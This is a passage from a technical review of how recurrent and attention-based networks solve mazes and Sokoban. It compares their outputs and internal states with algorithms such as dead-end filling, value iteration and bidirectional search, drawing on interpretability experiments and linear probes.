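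Knutson and colleagues suggest that these networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data, and that DT-Net's failures on other mazes are a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a network skilfully pursues something that matched the intended goal only during training. The imagined agent that seeks red things instead of doors has the same problem. DT-Net's designers wanted it to find the shortest path, but marking every square that is not in a dead end gave the same answers on the training mazes.

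### The same mistakes on mazes with loops

These two goals can give different answers when a maze has loops. Knutson and colleagues generated a loop-free maze, then opened each remaining wall between neighbouring rooms with a fixed probability, called the percolation. A 9×9 maze has 25 rooms and 40 possible openings between neighbouring rooms. The loop-free maze uses 24 of these, leaving 16 walls, and opening any of them creates a loop. With a percolation of 0.1, a 9×9 maze gets 1.6 extra openings on average.

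Knutson and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was a valid path of the shortest possible length. DT-Net's accuracy fell rapidly as percolation rose above 0, and PI-Net's fell almost identically. When DT-Net answered wrongly, the path it drew still included the maze's loops.

Dead-end filling makes this mistake too, because a loop has no dead end to start from. Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolations and compared its answers with DT-Net's. The answers matched on 98.8% of the mazes, including mazes where both were wrong.

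The agreement on loop-free mazes is weak evidence, because any correct algorithm would agree with DT-Net there. The mistakes that DT-Net shares with dead-end filling are much better evidence. A 9×9 maze has 81 pixels, so a network could be wrong in a huge number of ways and would rarely match the output of dead-end filling exactly by chance.

The shared mistakes are also evidence against the idea that the network finds distances and then traces the shortest route. Suppose a ring of squares were attached by a branch to B3 in the small maze. Neither the ring nor the branch would contain a dead end, so dead-end filling would keep both, although no shortest route from A1 to A6 passes through them. A loop with two equally short sides is less informative, because a method that draws every shortest path would also keep both sides.

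Matching answers cannot show which version of dead-end filling a network uses. The self-correcting version from the previous section, which records the directions of the start and the goal, leaves the same squares open in a maze with loops if all its records start at "no". Some of DT-Net's channels could also hold distances that its last layers do not use, and comparing answers would not reveal them.

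PI-Net agreed with dead-end filling much less often, but this may exaggerate the difference, since one wrong pixel counts as a disagreement. Its answers usually looked like those of dead-end filling, but in large mazes and mazes with many loops, they had gaps in the white lines. Knutson and colleagues conclude that PI-Net has learned a less accurate approximation of the same algorithm. The location of the gaps is worth checking. If they were mostly on the longer side of a loop, PI-Net might be comparing route lengths, which dead-end filling cannot do.

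### Starts with several exits

In the training mazes, the start is always at a dead end. Knutson and colleagues tested the networks on mazes with randomly chosen starts, still without loops. On 9×9 mazes, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. Some random starts are still dead ends, so DT-Net's accuracy on the others was probably lower than 0.72. Accuracy fell as the number of exits from the start rose, and running the networks for longer did not help.

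Dead-end filling solves all these mazes. For example, if the start of the small maze moved to A3, which has three exits, dead-end filling would block A1, A2 and the branch below, leaving the correct path from A3 to A6. DT-Net's failure on these mazes shows that it cannot be running dead-end filling exactly. The failure is no evidence for value iteration either, since value iteration and breadth-first search would also find the right path from any start.

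The failures seem to arise near the start position. The failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew, whereas errors that could arise anywhere along the path would become more common in larger mazes. On the 9×9 mazes, Knutson and colleagues found that the mistakes were often at the start position or right next to it.

One possible explanation is that the network learned to spread a positive mark from the start to every open square next to it, a shortcut that training never penalised. When the start is a dead end, this is always correct because the only open square next to it must be on the path. When the start has three exits, the shortcut would mark three squares, at most one of them correctly. This cannot explain every failure, because some wrong answers were missing large parts of the correct path.

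### Retraining on mazes with loops

DT-Net's training mazes had no loops, so Knutson and colleagues trained new copies on 9×9 mazes with different percolations. They also trained IT-Net, a simpler substitute for PI-Net that is easier to train, and an ordinary 30-layer network that cannot run longer on larger mazes.

The following table shows how common loops are in 9×9 mazes at each percolation, calculated from the 16 walls that could open.

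| Training percolation | Average extra openings | Mazes with at least one loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 8 | more than 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 15.8 | practically 100% |

Raising the training percolation from 0 to 0.01 greatly improved accuracy across all the test mazes, especially for DT-Net. At 0.01, about one training maze in seven has a loop, and most of those have only one. Some improvement was likely because most of the test mazes had loops, but the improvement was surprisingly large for such a small change.

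Knutson's thesis on this work, *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes* (2025), interprets the jump as the network switching to emulating a different algorithm. The conference paper says only that the jump may indicate this. The retrained networks' answers were less consistent than the original DT-Net's, and Knutson and colleagues could not match them to any algorithm.

Training on mazes with more loops also made the networks worse at generalizing to larger mazes. The copy of DT-Net trained on loop-free mazes solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. Overall accuracy increased as the training percolation rose, but the networks did less well as the test mazes differed more from the training mazes in size or percolation.

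Larger mazes have more walls that can open, which accounts for some of the difficulty. At a percolation of 0.1, a 29×29 maze gets about 20 extra openings, compared with 1.6 in a 9×9 maze. Choosing the shorter side of a loop may also be harder to extend to long routes than filling dead ends. A mark that means "not on the path" is as clear after five hundred squares as it is after five. To choose between routes, however, a network must track small differences between long distances, and mazes with 25 rooms provide little training in this.

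Networks that learn from problems with loops can sometimes solve harder ones. Matlock and colleagues gave their network the connections between squares directly, instead of a picture, and it learned to find shortest paths with three passes back and forth. They trained it on problems with one to four possible routes, and it also worked on problems with five to ten. This test differs from Knutson and colleagues' because the number of routes increased and the network did not have to recognise walls.

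When trained only on mazes without loops, IT-Net solved more mazes with loops than DT-Net and the other networks trained the same way. In two examples from Knutson and colleagues, it drew a single valid route instead of the whole loop, although one of the routes was longer than necessary. Networks trained on loop-free mazes can therefore learn dead-end filling, but not all of them do.

### A solver with readable weights

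A much smaller solver makes it easier to see where dead-end filling comes from and what it lacks. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) trained a solver called CRAM on 1,000 mazes of 30×30 squares, each with only one path between the start and the goal. CRAM turns each open square on or off and gives the whole board a score called its energy. The energy is a sum of penalties for individual squares and for pairs of nearby squares. The same penalties apply everywhere in the maze, so CRAM has only 18 to learn.

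To solve a maze, CRAM starts with every open square on. It repeatedly changes a random square whose energy would fall as a result, and stops when no change would lower the energy. CRAM solved all 1,000 test mazes after each of three training runs, and each run took about 0.13 seconds.

A simplified version shows why this fills dead ends. Suppose every square that is on adds 3 to the energy, and every pair of neighbouring squares that are both on subtracts 2. The start and the goal always stay on and add nothing themselves. Turning off a square with one active neighbour lowers the energy by 1 (−3 + 2), while turning off a square with two raises it by 1 (−3 + 4). In the small maze, the energy starts at 5. At first only turning off B3 lowers it, then only B2, then only B1, and the search stops at the correct path with an energy of 2.

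The correct path does not have the lowest possible energy. If A2 to A5 were also off, the energy would be 0, but the search cannot reach that state because turning off any one of them first would raise the energy. In the trained solver, a board with nothing drawn between the start and the goal also had lower energy than the solution on every maze that Hoover and colleagues used for development. Dead-end filling therefore comes partly from the learned energy function and partly from the researchers' choice to start with every square on and change one square at a time.

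CRAM solved none of the test mazes in Maze-Hard, the benchmark with loops on which He and Wu tested their wave. The plain energy cannot store distances to the goal, and the solver needs those distances to choose which way to go around a loop. The benchmark also accepts only one path per maze, although every maze used for development had at least 512 shortest paths. The score of zero therefore also reflects the difficulty of picking the accepted path from equally short ones.

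Hoover and colleagues then added a hidden layer with one number, *z*, for each open square. Before CRAM draws anything, it repeats this update until the numbers settle:

$$z_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_{j} z_j + g_i\Big)$$

The sum runs over the open neighbours of square *i*, and $g_i$ is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The solver learns *m*, which must be greater than 4. A square has at most four neighbours, so each update shrinks the largest error to at most 4/*m* of its previous size. The numbers therefore converge to the same values whatever their initial values, as in discounted value iteration.

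With *m* = 5, the values in the small maze are 0.209 at A6, 0.0436 at A5, 0.0091 at A4 and 0.0020 at A3, falling by a factor of about five with each step. Each square adds up its neighbours' values, whereas a Bellman backup would take the best one. A2 and B1 are equally far from the goal, but B1 has a slightly larger value (0.000415 against 0.000414) because the longer dead end behind it adds more indirect routes.

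CRAM uses these numbers to link each square to a neighbour closer to the goal, breaking ties with learned preferences between directions. The links form a tree that leads to the goal, so the loops no longer matter. CRAM then starts with every square on and removes the tips of the tree, leaving the path. It has 29 learned numbers in total and solved 999 of the 1,000 test mazes in each of three training runs. In the maze it failed on, a dead end six squares long beside the path stayed on because its squares kept one another on through the pair costs.

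This extended solver combines both patterns, using a wave from the goal to supply something like distances and dead-end filling to draw the answer. Its success does not show that DT-Net would learn the same combination from mazes with loops, because Hoover and colleagues designed the hidden layer specifically for distances. But a network that reliably chooses the shorter side of a loop needs information about route lengths, so copies of DT-Net trained on mazes with loops are a more promising place to look for stored distances or values than the original.

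### Matching answers, steps and interventions

Knutson and colleagues say that a network "emulates" an algorithm when its answers match the algorithm's. The match would be closer if the network also reproduced the algorithm's intermediate steps. According to Knutson and colleagues, *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that DT-Net also matches the intermediate steps of dead-end filling. The match would be closer still if the network reacted as the algorithm does when researchers change its internal state.

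The table compares each network with dead-end filling by these three standards. A dash means that the studies discussed here provide no such comparison.

| Network | Answers | Intermediate steps | Response to interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT-Net | Identical on 98.8% of mazes with dead-end starts, but wrong on many with other starts | Negative marks spread from dead ends; Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues provide further evidence | Recovers from another maze's activations, which rules out permanent blocking |
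| PI-Net | Similar, but with gaps | – | – |
| NeuralSolver | – | In a few mazes plotted by Esteves and colleagues, the state settles first at dead ends | – |
| Matlock and colleagues' wave network | – | Wrong branches disappear over successive passes | – |
| CRAM without the hidden layer | Correct on all test mazes with one path | Each move turns off one dead-end square | – |

CRAM's match is the most complete, because Hoover and colleagues could read its costs and follow each move. For the other networks, the evidence about steps comes mostly from pictures of a few mazes. A more systematic test would compare the order in which squares disappear from the answer with the order in which dead-end filling blocks them. One iteration may not correspond to one round of filling, because DT-Net's five convolutions can carry a signal across more than two squares of corridor in each iteration.

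Even if the order matched perfectly, some doubt would remain, because the drawn answer shows only part of the network's state. Zhou and colleagues' freezing experiment showed that updates to DT-Net's hidden state at a pixel still matter after the answer there is correct.

To test the algorithm more directly, researchers could copy the hidden state of A2, which is on the path, into B3 in the small maze and restore it after every iteration. If the network fills dead ends, B3 should no longer count as one, and the branch from B1 to B3 should stay in the answer. In value iteration, the same change would raise B3's value from 0.590 to 0.729, too little to change the best move anywhere between A1 and A6, so the drawn path should stay the same.

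## What changes when the network is not recurrent or not convolutional

DT-Net applies the same weights at every iteration, and its convolutions connect each square only to nearby ones. Either property could explain why its answers spread from square to square. Researchers have also trained maze solvers that lack one of these properties, so we can check whether answers still spread this way without it.

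### Convolution without recurrence

A convolutional network doesn't need recurrence to spread a signal. Copying Ringel and de Bem's hand-chosen weights into every layer of an ordinary deep network would produce the same wave. But in training, the network would have to learn the rule separately for each layer, and the wave would stop at the last layer.

Recurrence makes little difference to performance when the test mazes are the same size as the training mazes. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) compared recurrent and non-recurrent networks on mazes of 9×9, 11×11 and 13×13 squares, with 50,000 training mazes and 10,000 test mazes of each size. The recurrent networks performed much like non-recurrent networks of the same depth.

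The gap between recurrent and ordinary networks appears when the test mazes are larger than the training mazes. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained on 9×9 mazes did better on 13×13 mazes than ordinary networks of the same depth, at every depth they compared. Extra iterations cannot explain this, because the depths were equal, but the number of weights might. The internal layers had 512 channels, so a 3×3 convolution between two of them has about 2.4 million weights. An ordinary network with 44 such layers has roughly 100 million, while a recurrent network reuses the same few layers. The recurrent network may generalise better because one rule works at any distance from the goal, or because it has fewer weights with which to memorise its training mazes.

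It is hard to tell why FF-Net, Knutson and colleagues' ordinary 30-layer network, fails on large mazes, since it may have learned a poor rule or have too few layers. Reading out its answer after each layer would be more informative. If negative marks spread inward from the dead ends, as they do in DT-Net, that would show that the pattern does not depend on shared weights.

### Attention and the Maze-Hard scores

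An attention layer can move information between any two squares in the maze, whereas a convolutional layer can move it only a limited distance. For each square, the attention layer computes a score for every square in the maze, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those squares. The weights depend on the contents of the squares, so the layer can draw on a neighbour in one maze and on the far corner in another.

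The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) are recurrent networks built from non-convolutional layers. HRM has 27 million weights and two modules, one of which updates its state more often than the other. TRM uses a single small network for both roles. On Maze-Hard, which has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes of 30×30 squares, HRM scored 74.5% and TRM 85.3% in the papers that introduced them.

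Glass, Zhang and Swoboda compared TRM with STRM, a version with only one state, in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026). They also found a fault in TRM's training data. TRM's program makes extra examples by rotating and reflecting each maze together with its stored path. The program that generated the benchmark chose among equally short paths by a fixed rule, which a rotated path usually breaks. The extra examples therefore taught TRM to draw paths that the test marks as wrong. Glass and colleagues fixed this by recomputing the path for every rotated or reflected maze.

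| Model and training | Maze-Hard mazes solved |
|---|---|
| HRM, original paper | 74.5% |
| TRM, original paper | 85.3% |
| TRM, no rotated or reflected mazes | 84.6% |
| TRM, paths rotated and reflected with the mazes | 11.7% |
| TRM, paths recomputed | 94.5% |
| STRM, paths recomputed | 94.2% |

Each of the last two scores is an average over two training runs, with each run scored at the point where it did best on the test mazes. By the end of training, one of the TRM runs had dropped to 72.1%.

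Changing only the training paths changed TRM's Maze-Hard score by more than 80 points, far more than any difference between HRM, TRM and STRM. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well an architecture finds routes, let alone how it finds them.

Direct connections between all squares are not enough to solve mazes. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that TRM solved 60.8% of the mazes with attention, but none with fixed learned weights between every pair of squares instead. These weights cannot change with the position of the walls, and the network has to learn a separate set for each square. A hybrid of attention and a layer that processes the squares in sequence solved 80.6%, though scores varied between 6% and 85% during training.

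### How quickly the path appears

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) tracked HRM's answers on 300 Maze-Hard mazes. HRM works in 16 segments and can produce a complete answer after each one. After the first segment, 24.7% of its answers were valid paths, which connected the start to the goal without crossing a wall or branching. After the second segment, 88.7% were valid, and the share then levelled off near 93%.

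A wave that advanced one square per segment would cover only 16 squares by the end, while the shortest paths in Maze-Hard have more than 110 steps. Each segment consists of six module runs with four attention layers each, or 24 layers in total, so a wave that advanced one square per layer would cover 48 squares in two segments. Two such waves, one from the start and one from the goal, would cover 96 squares between them and still not meet. HRM must therefore move information along the route faster than one square per layer, if it follows the route at all.

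This does not rule out a wave that covers several squares per layer. Plain dead-end filling can finish sooner than a wave, but it would keep the loops that Maze-Hard contains. Measuring how the number of layers grows with path length would help, but it would require other mazes because all the paths in Maze-Hard are long.

HRM also recovers less well than DT-Net when its state is overwritten. Rodrigues and Kang replaced the state of HRM's more frequently updated module with the state from another maze. When they did this at the fifth segment, the share of valid paths fell 43 points from 92%, although at least 11 segments remained to correct the error. DT-Net solved essentially every maze after a similar swap. HRM receives the maze again at every update of this state, so it had the information it needed to recover. Eleven segments contain 44 such updates, enough for value iteration with a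 discount of 0.9 to shrink an error to a hundredth of its size.

Rodrigues and Kang also tried to read each square's distance to the start and the goal from HRM's activations, using linear formulas fitted to examples. They marked those scores as unreliable, so it remains unknown whether HRM stores anything like a map of distances.

### Attention can still act locally

A network that can connect distant squares may still rely mostly on interactions between neighbouring ones. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, added noise to the state of one square on the path and measured where the other activations changed. In the less frequently updated state, 37% of the change in HRM and 58% in TRM was within one step of that square along the path, compared with 2.6% if the change had been spread evenly.

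These percentages include the disturbed square itself. If the change were spread evenly over a path of about 115 squares, the disturbed square and its two neighbours would hold 2.6% of it. Each layer adds its input to its output, so part of the noise stays in place even if nothing passes to the neighbours. The local share may therefore reflect noise that stayed in place as much as local communication. In TRM, only 3.9% of the change was still within one step after another cycle of updates, so the disturbance did eventually spread widely.

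Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, come closest to testing locality by itself. They trained a recurrent attention network with 32,000 weights on Maze-unique, a set of 30×30 mazes that each have exactly one shortest path, 100 to 140 squares long. The network solved 18.6% of the test mazes, and 99.4% when they blocked attention between non-adjacent squares.

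The unrestricted network could learn to do anything the restricted one can, so the gain must come from easier training. A network with full attention has to learn from 1,000 mazes which squares are neighbours. In TRM, for example, the squares form one long list, and the square directly below another comes 30 places later.

The explanation for the gain depends on which connections remained, and these differ between the main text and the appendix. In the main text, the graph links neighbouring open squares, which would give the network the positions of the walls. Part of the gain could then come from that information. In the appendix, the graph links every square to its four neighbours on the grid and to shared units for its row, its column and the whole maze. Those units would let information cross the maze in a few rounds, so the network would not be purely local.

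Salvatori and colleagues' own model has no attention and passes messages along the links of the graph. One version determined its own number of rounds, which was about 200 on average, enough for a message to travel a path of 140 squares from neighbour to neighbour. However, it could stop only after a multiple of 144 rounds, so the average is a poor measure of how many rounds it needed.

### Networks that list the moves

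In the Continuous Thought Machine (CTM; Darlow, Regan and colleagues, 2025), each neuron has its own weights and computes its next activity from a short history of incoming signals. At every internal step, the network uses attention to read part of an encoded image of the maze. It has no grid of states that it updates in place. *Continuous Memory Machines* (Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) adds a long-term memory to the CTM to make the Continuous Memory Machine (CMM).

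Both networks had 50 internal steps to solve mazes of 39×39 squares. They had to produce a list of moves, and a maze counted as solved only if the whole list was right. All the networks in the table had a budget of 10 million weights.

| Network | Correct moves | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 50.6% | 2.7% |
| CTM | 88.8% | 37.4% |
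| CMM | 96.3% | 61.6% |

The share of mazes solved varied greatly between training runs, with standard deviations of 39 percentage points for the CTM and 35 for the CMM. The best CMM run solved 90.7%. The LSTM's low score shows that recurrence alone doesn't produce a good maze solver.

As the CMM predicts the moves, its attention travels along the route through the maze, as the CTM's does. The attention follows a single path, whereas a breadth-first wave enters every branch, so it looks more like the tracing stage that a network needs after a wave has passed. To take the right turn at each junction, the network must either have already computed which branch leads to the goal or revise its answer later. The attention pictures alone cannot show which it does.

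The CMM's advantage was clearest on longer paths, where the results also varied most. But accuracy by path length is hard to interpret here, because the network must get more moves right on a longer path. If each move independently had a 96.3% chance of being correct, the network would get 47% of 20-move lists entirely right and 15% of 50-move lists. Accuracy would therefore fall with length even if the network found every part of the route equally quickly.

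### The same comparison in Sokoban

Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and several other networks on Sokoban by reinforcement learning. After a billion moves of training, DRC(3,3) solved about 99% of the test levels. A residual network, a deep convolutional network without recurrence, solved about 96%. Evidently, a network can solve most of these levels without carrying a plan from one move to the next, although such a plan may help with the rest.

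Removing the grid lowered performance more. A recurrent network with the same number of layers and ticks, but with an ordinary LSTM memory that is not arranged by square, solved about 74% of levels. This supports the idea that storing information square by square makes Sokoban easier to learn. The change removed both local connections and weight sharing between squares, so it is unclear which mattered more.

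The VIN scored lowest of these networks, at about 56%, despite having value iteration built in. One likely reason is that its value map holds only one number per square, which cannot cover every arrangement of the boxes. The result is evidence against this form of value iteration as a way to play Sokoban. DRC(3,3) could still compute values, since it has many channels and could store them in another form.

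### The missing controlled experiment

These studies changed much more than recurrence or locality, as the following table shows.

| Network | Training problems | Required answer | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT-Net | Loop-free 9×9 mazes | Path marked on the grid | Much larger mazes |
| HRM and TRM | 1,000 mazes of 30×30, with loops | One particular shortest path on the grid | Same size |
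| CTM and CMM | 39×39 mazes | List of moves | Same size |
| DRC(3,3) | Sokoban levels | Next move | New levels of the same size |

The training objectives differ too. DT-Net and HRM are trained on an error for every square, the CTM and CMM are trained on an error for every move in the list, and the DRC is trained only on rewards. Any of these differences could change the algorithm that a network learns. For example, dead-end filling was enough to solve DT-Net's training mazes but would not be enough for Maze-Hard.

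In a controlled experiment, researchers would train four networks on the same mazes: one with local connections and weights shared across iterations, one with only local connections, one with only shared weights, and one with neither. The networks would need the same training objective and output format, and similar numbers of weights and layers. The researchers would then record the layer at which each square's answer becomes correct, using mazes of the same size whose path lengths and branch depths vary independently.

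Salvatori and colleagues' restricted and unrestricted attention networks could provide half of this comparison. The unrestricted network solves 18.6% of its mazes, so it may not have learned a consistent method and would first need more weights or more training mazes. If its answers then appeared all over the maze at once, while the restricted network's answers spread along the corridors, local connections would be the likely cause of the spreading. If both networks' answers spread along the corridors, the maze task itself would be the more likely cause, since the unrestricted network could solve it in other ways.

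## Signs of planning in Sokoban agents: thinking time and linear probes

A maze network outputs its whole path, which researchers can compare with the output of known algorithms. A DRC agent outputs only its next move, so any plan it has for the boxes must be in its activations. Researchers have looked for signs of such a plan by giving the agent extra time before its first move and by training simple classifiers to predict its later moves from its activations.

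### Inside DRC(3,3)

DRC(3,3) begins with an encoder, a pair of convolutions that turn the picture of the board into 32 channels. Three recurrent layers follow, each with 32 channels and 3×3 kernels. They are ConvLSTMs, in which every square has its own LSTM memory and convolutions compute the gates. For each square and channel, a layer stores a cell state *c*, which is its memory, and an output *h*, which it passes on:

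$$c_{new} = f\,c_{old} + i\,u, \qquad h = o \tanh(c_{new})$$

Here *f* is the forget gate, *i* is the input gate and *u* is the new content. The output gate *o* controls how much of the memory other layers receive.

Each layer computes these four quantities from the encoded board, the output of the layer below and its own previous output. The first layer has no layer below it, so it receives the third layer's output from the previous tick. This link connects the three ticks within each step, and each step to the next, in one long computation. Each layer also receives the whole-board averages and maxima mentioned in the first section and an input that marks the edge of the board.

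After the third tick, a fully connected layer turns the result into 256 numbers. From these, the network computes a probability for each move and an estimate of the return. Judging by the layer sizes, this fully connected layer holds 819,456 of the 1,285,125 weights in the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024, and the three recurrent layers hold 446,400.

Only the fully connected layer limits the network to a 10×10 board. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with small classifiers that read the next move from each square and pool the results. The recurrent layers could then solve some larger levels, including one of 13×17 squares. They also solved long zigzag levels up to 15×15, but failed at 16×16 and above no matter how much extra time they had.

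### Training from rewards alone

The training is model-free, meaning the agent has no separate program that predicts the result of a move. As the agent plays levels, training makes a move more likely if the return that followed was higher than the agent's estimate, and less likely if it was lower, without requiring or scoring a plan.

The rewards are those given in the first section, though Guez and colleagues report a penalty per step of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues trained with a discount of 0.97. The levels come from Boxoban, a public collection of computer-generated levels with four boxes each. Its "unfiltered" training set has 900,000 levels. Guez and colleagues made the medium and hard sets by keeping levels that trained agents had failed to solve.

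The main studies examined separately trained agents. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent trained for 2 billion steps and solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of the medium levels. Bush and colleagues' agent, described in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained for 250 million steps and received seven numbers per square instead of a picture.

### Extra time before the first move

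Guez and colleagues forced trained agents to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the network kept computing while the board stayed the same. On 5,000 medium levels, this raised the success rate of five DRC networks by about 5%. An LSTM whose memory was not arranged by square did not improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test by showing the network the first observation several times and ignoring the moves it chose. Six of these thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and more than 16 lowered it slightly. On levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no extra time. The thinking steps led it to place the first three boxes later and the fourth sooner. The extra time therefore seems to prevent early pushes that earn a quick reward but make the level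 unsolvable.

Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer optimal solutions. But the number of thinking steps hardly correlated with the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, examined. If the network searches, it probably doesn't search the way A\* does.

By itself, a benefit from extra thinking time is weak evidence of planning. DT-Net also solves more mazes when it runs longer, but its answers match those of dead-end filling.

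Bush and colleagues designed a more specific test. In their levels, the agent starts next to a box, with a target just beyond it. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate reward, but the target is at the entrance to a corridor, and the agent still has to reach another box at the far end. The researchers varied the corridor's length and recorded how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels.

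| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

(In one passage, they give the second length as 4.) Each additional step of three ticks was enough for about four more squares of corridor. That is roughly 1.3 squares per tick, well below the three that the layers' convolutions allow.

This comes close to the test missing from the maze studies, because the route length varies while the board size stays fixed. The result suggests that information has to travel along the corridor before the agent can choose the right first move. That information could be a planned route extended square by square or values spreading from the far end, since both would take longer in a longer corridor.

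### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a circle back to its starting position without touching a box, even though every step has a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it learned to do this because pacing gives the network more time to compute.

The rewards make this plausible. In the first section's example, solving the level gave a return 20 higher than failing. Six steps of pacing lower the return by 0.6. Without discounting, this pacing raises the expected return if it increases the chance of success by more than 3 percentage points.

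Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels, and most of them began within the first five steps. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps before its first move removed about 75% of the early cycles. They also replaced cycles, just before they began, with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), their summary of an earlier version, reports that 82.39% of cycles disappeared after this replacement.

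They then trained new agents that could choose to do nothing, at a lower penalty than moving. The lower the penalty, the more often the agents stood still, but the total number of steps they spent cycling or standing still remained about the same. Most pacing therefore seems to serve as waiting time, although some cycles may be accidents.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a classifier to detect pacing from the network's activations, but it did poorly. The network can pace without keeping track of whether it is pacing. It may simply have learned to make harmless moves while its plan for the boxes is incomplete.

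### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from a network's activations. Researchers run the network, record its activations, label each recording with the correct answer, and train the probe on these pairs. The network's own weights do not change. For each possible answer *k*, the probe computes a score:

$$\text{score}_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Here *g* is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights of the same length. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. It can do little calculation itself, so accurate predictions suggest that the activations already contain the answer in a simple form.

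Bush and colleagues trained probes for two facts about each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Suppose the agent stands on the first square of a corridor, a box is on the second, and a target is on the fourth. The agent solves the level by pushing right twice. At the start, the box push direction is "right" on the second and third squares and "never" elsewhere. The agent approach direction is "from the left" on the same two squares. After the first push, both labels are "never" everywhere except on the third square. The labels depend on the agent's later moves, so one can assign them only after it has finished the level.

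Bush and colleagues recorded 3,000 episodes to train the probes and 1,000 to test them, with separate probes for each of the three layers. A 1×1 probe reads the 32 cell-state numbers on one square and has 160 weights. A 3×3 probe also reads the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would often be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for the five labels. The F1 score for a label combines the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct with the share of true cases that the probe finds. A probe that always predicted "never" would score zero on the other four labels, so its macro F1 score could be at most 0.2.

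They also trained baseline probes on the raw observation of the board. The probes on the agent's activations did far better, so the network must have computed information that a linear probe can't get from the observation. This comparison does not show that the information is about a plan, since the network could have computed other features of the board that happen to predict its moves.

The 3×3 probes did only slightly better than the 1×1 probes, whereas the baseline improved considerably with the larger patch. The planned direction therefore seems to be stored at the square itself. This is evidence against a map that stores only one value per square. In the small maze, the 0.81 on A3 is not enough to tell that the best move is to go right, because that requires comparing the values of A4, A2 and B1, which a 1×1 probe at A3 does not have access to. But the result is compatible with a network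 that stores four action values on each square, because a 1×1 probe could pick the largest.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own agent, using both the cell states and the outputs of all three layers. On hard levels, after the first five steps, F1 was 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. The box probe correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

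The box probe provides further evidence about pacing. At the start of a cycle, its F1 was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in levels without a cycle. F1 then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 outside them. This faster improvement is weaker evidence than the experiments with thinking steps, because a poor plan has more room to improve.

### How the decoded plans grow

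Bush and colleagues drew the 1×1 probes' predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a gap or a wrong turn that later disappeared. The box routes had fewer mistakes than the agent's route. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans the boxes' routes and adds the agent's movements where needed.

In levels built to make the process easy to see, some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. Several could grow in the same tick, and two partial routes could meet in the middle. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search, which explores from both ends at once. Value iteration spreads information only backward from rewards, so the routes growing forward from the boxes do not resemble it.

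The planned routes also changed when they would not have solved the level. In one level, the first plan pushed a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced it. In another level, two boxes initially had routes to the same target. One box could reach only that target, and the other box's route switched to a free target.

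Bush and colleagues then changed levels while the agent was playing. In all five examples where a new wall blocked a planned route, the network formed another route. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three examples and stayed the same in two. Value iteration would eventually find the shorter route in every case, since it keeps recomputing each value from its neighbours. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may instead stop revising a route once it is complete.

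The network also planned box routes in levels with no agent, so these routes do not have to start from the agent's position. It sometimes lost the plans after many steps.

These examples don't show how often such cases occur, but there is more systematic evidence that plans improve over time. Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps in each of 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. In all three layers, the decoded plans predicted what the agent later did steadily better as the ticks passed.

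*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in new Sokoban agents that run their layers only once per step. At first, the probes recovered more of the planned route from a four-layer agent than from a two-layer one. The two-layer agent caught up within a few steps, and both solved almost the same number of levels. An agent can evidently keep building a plan while it moves.

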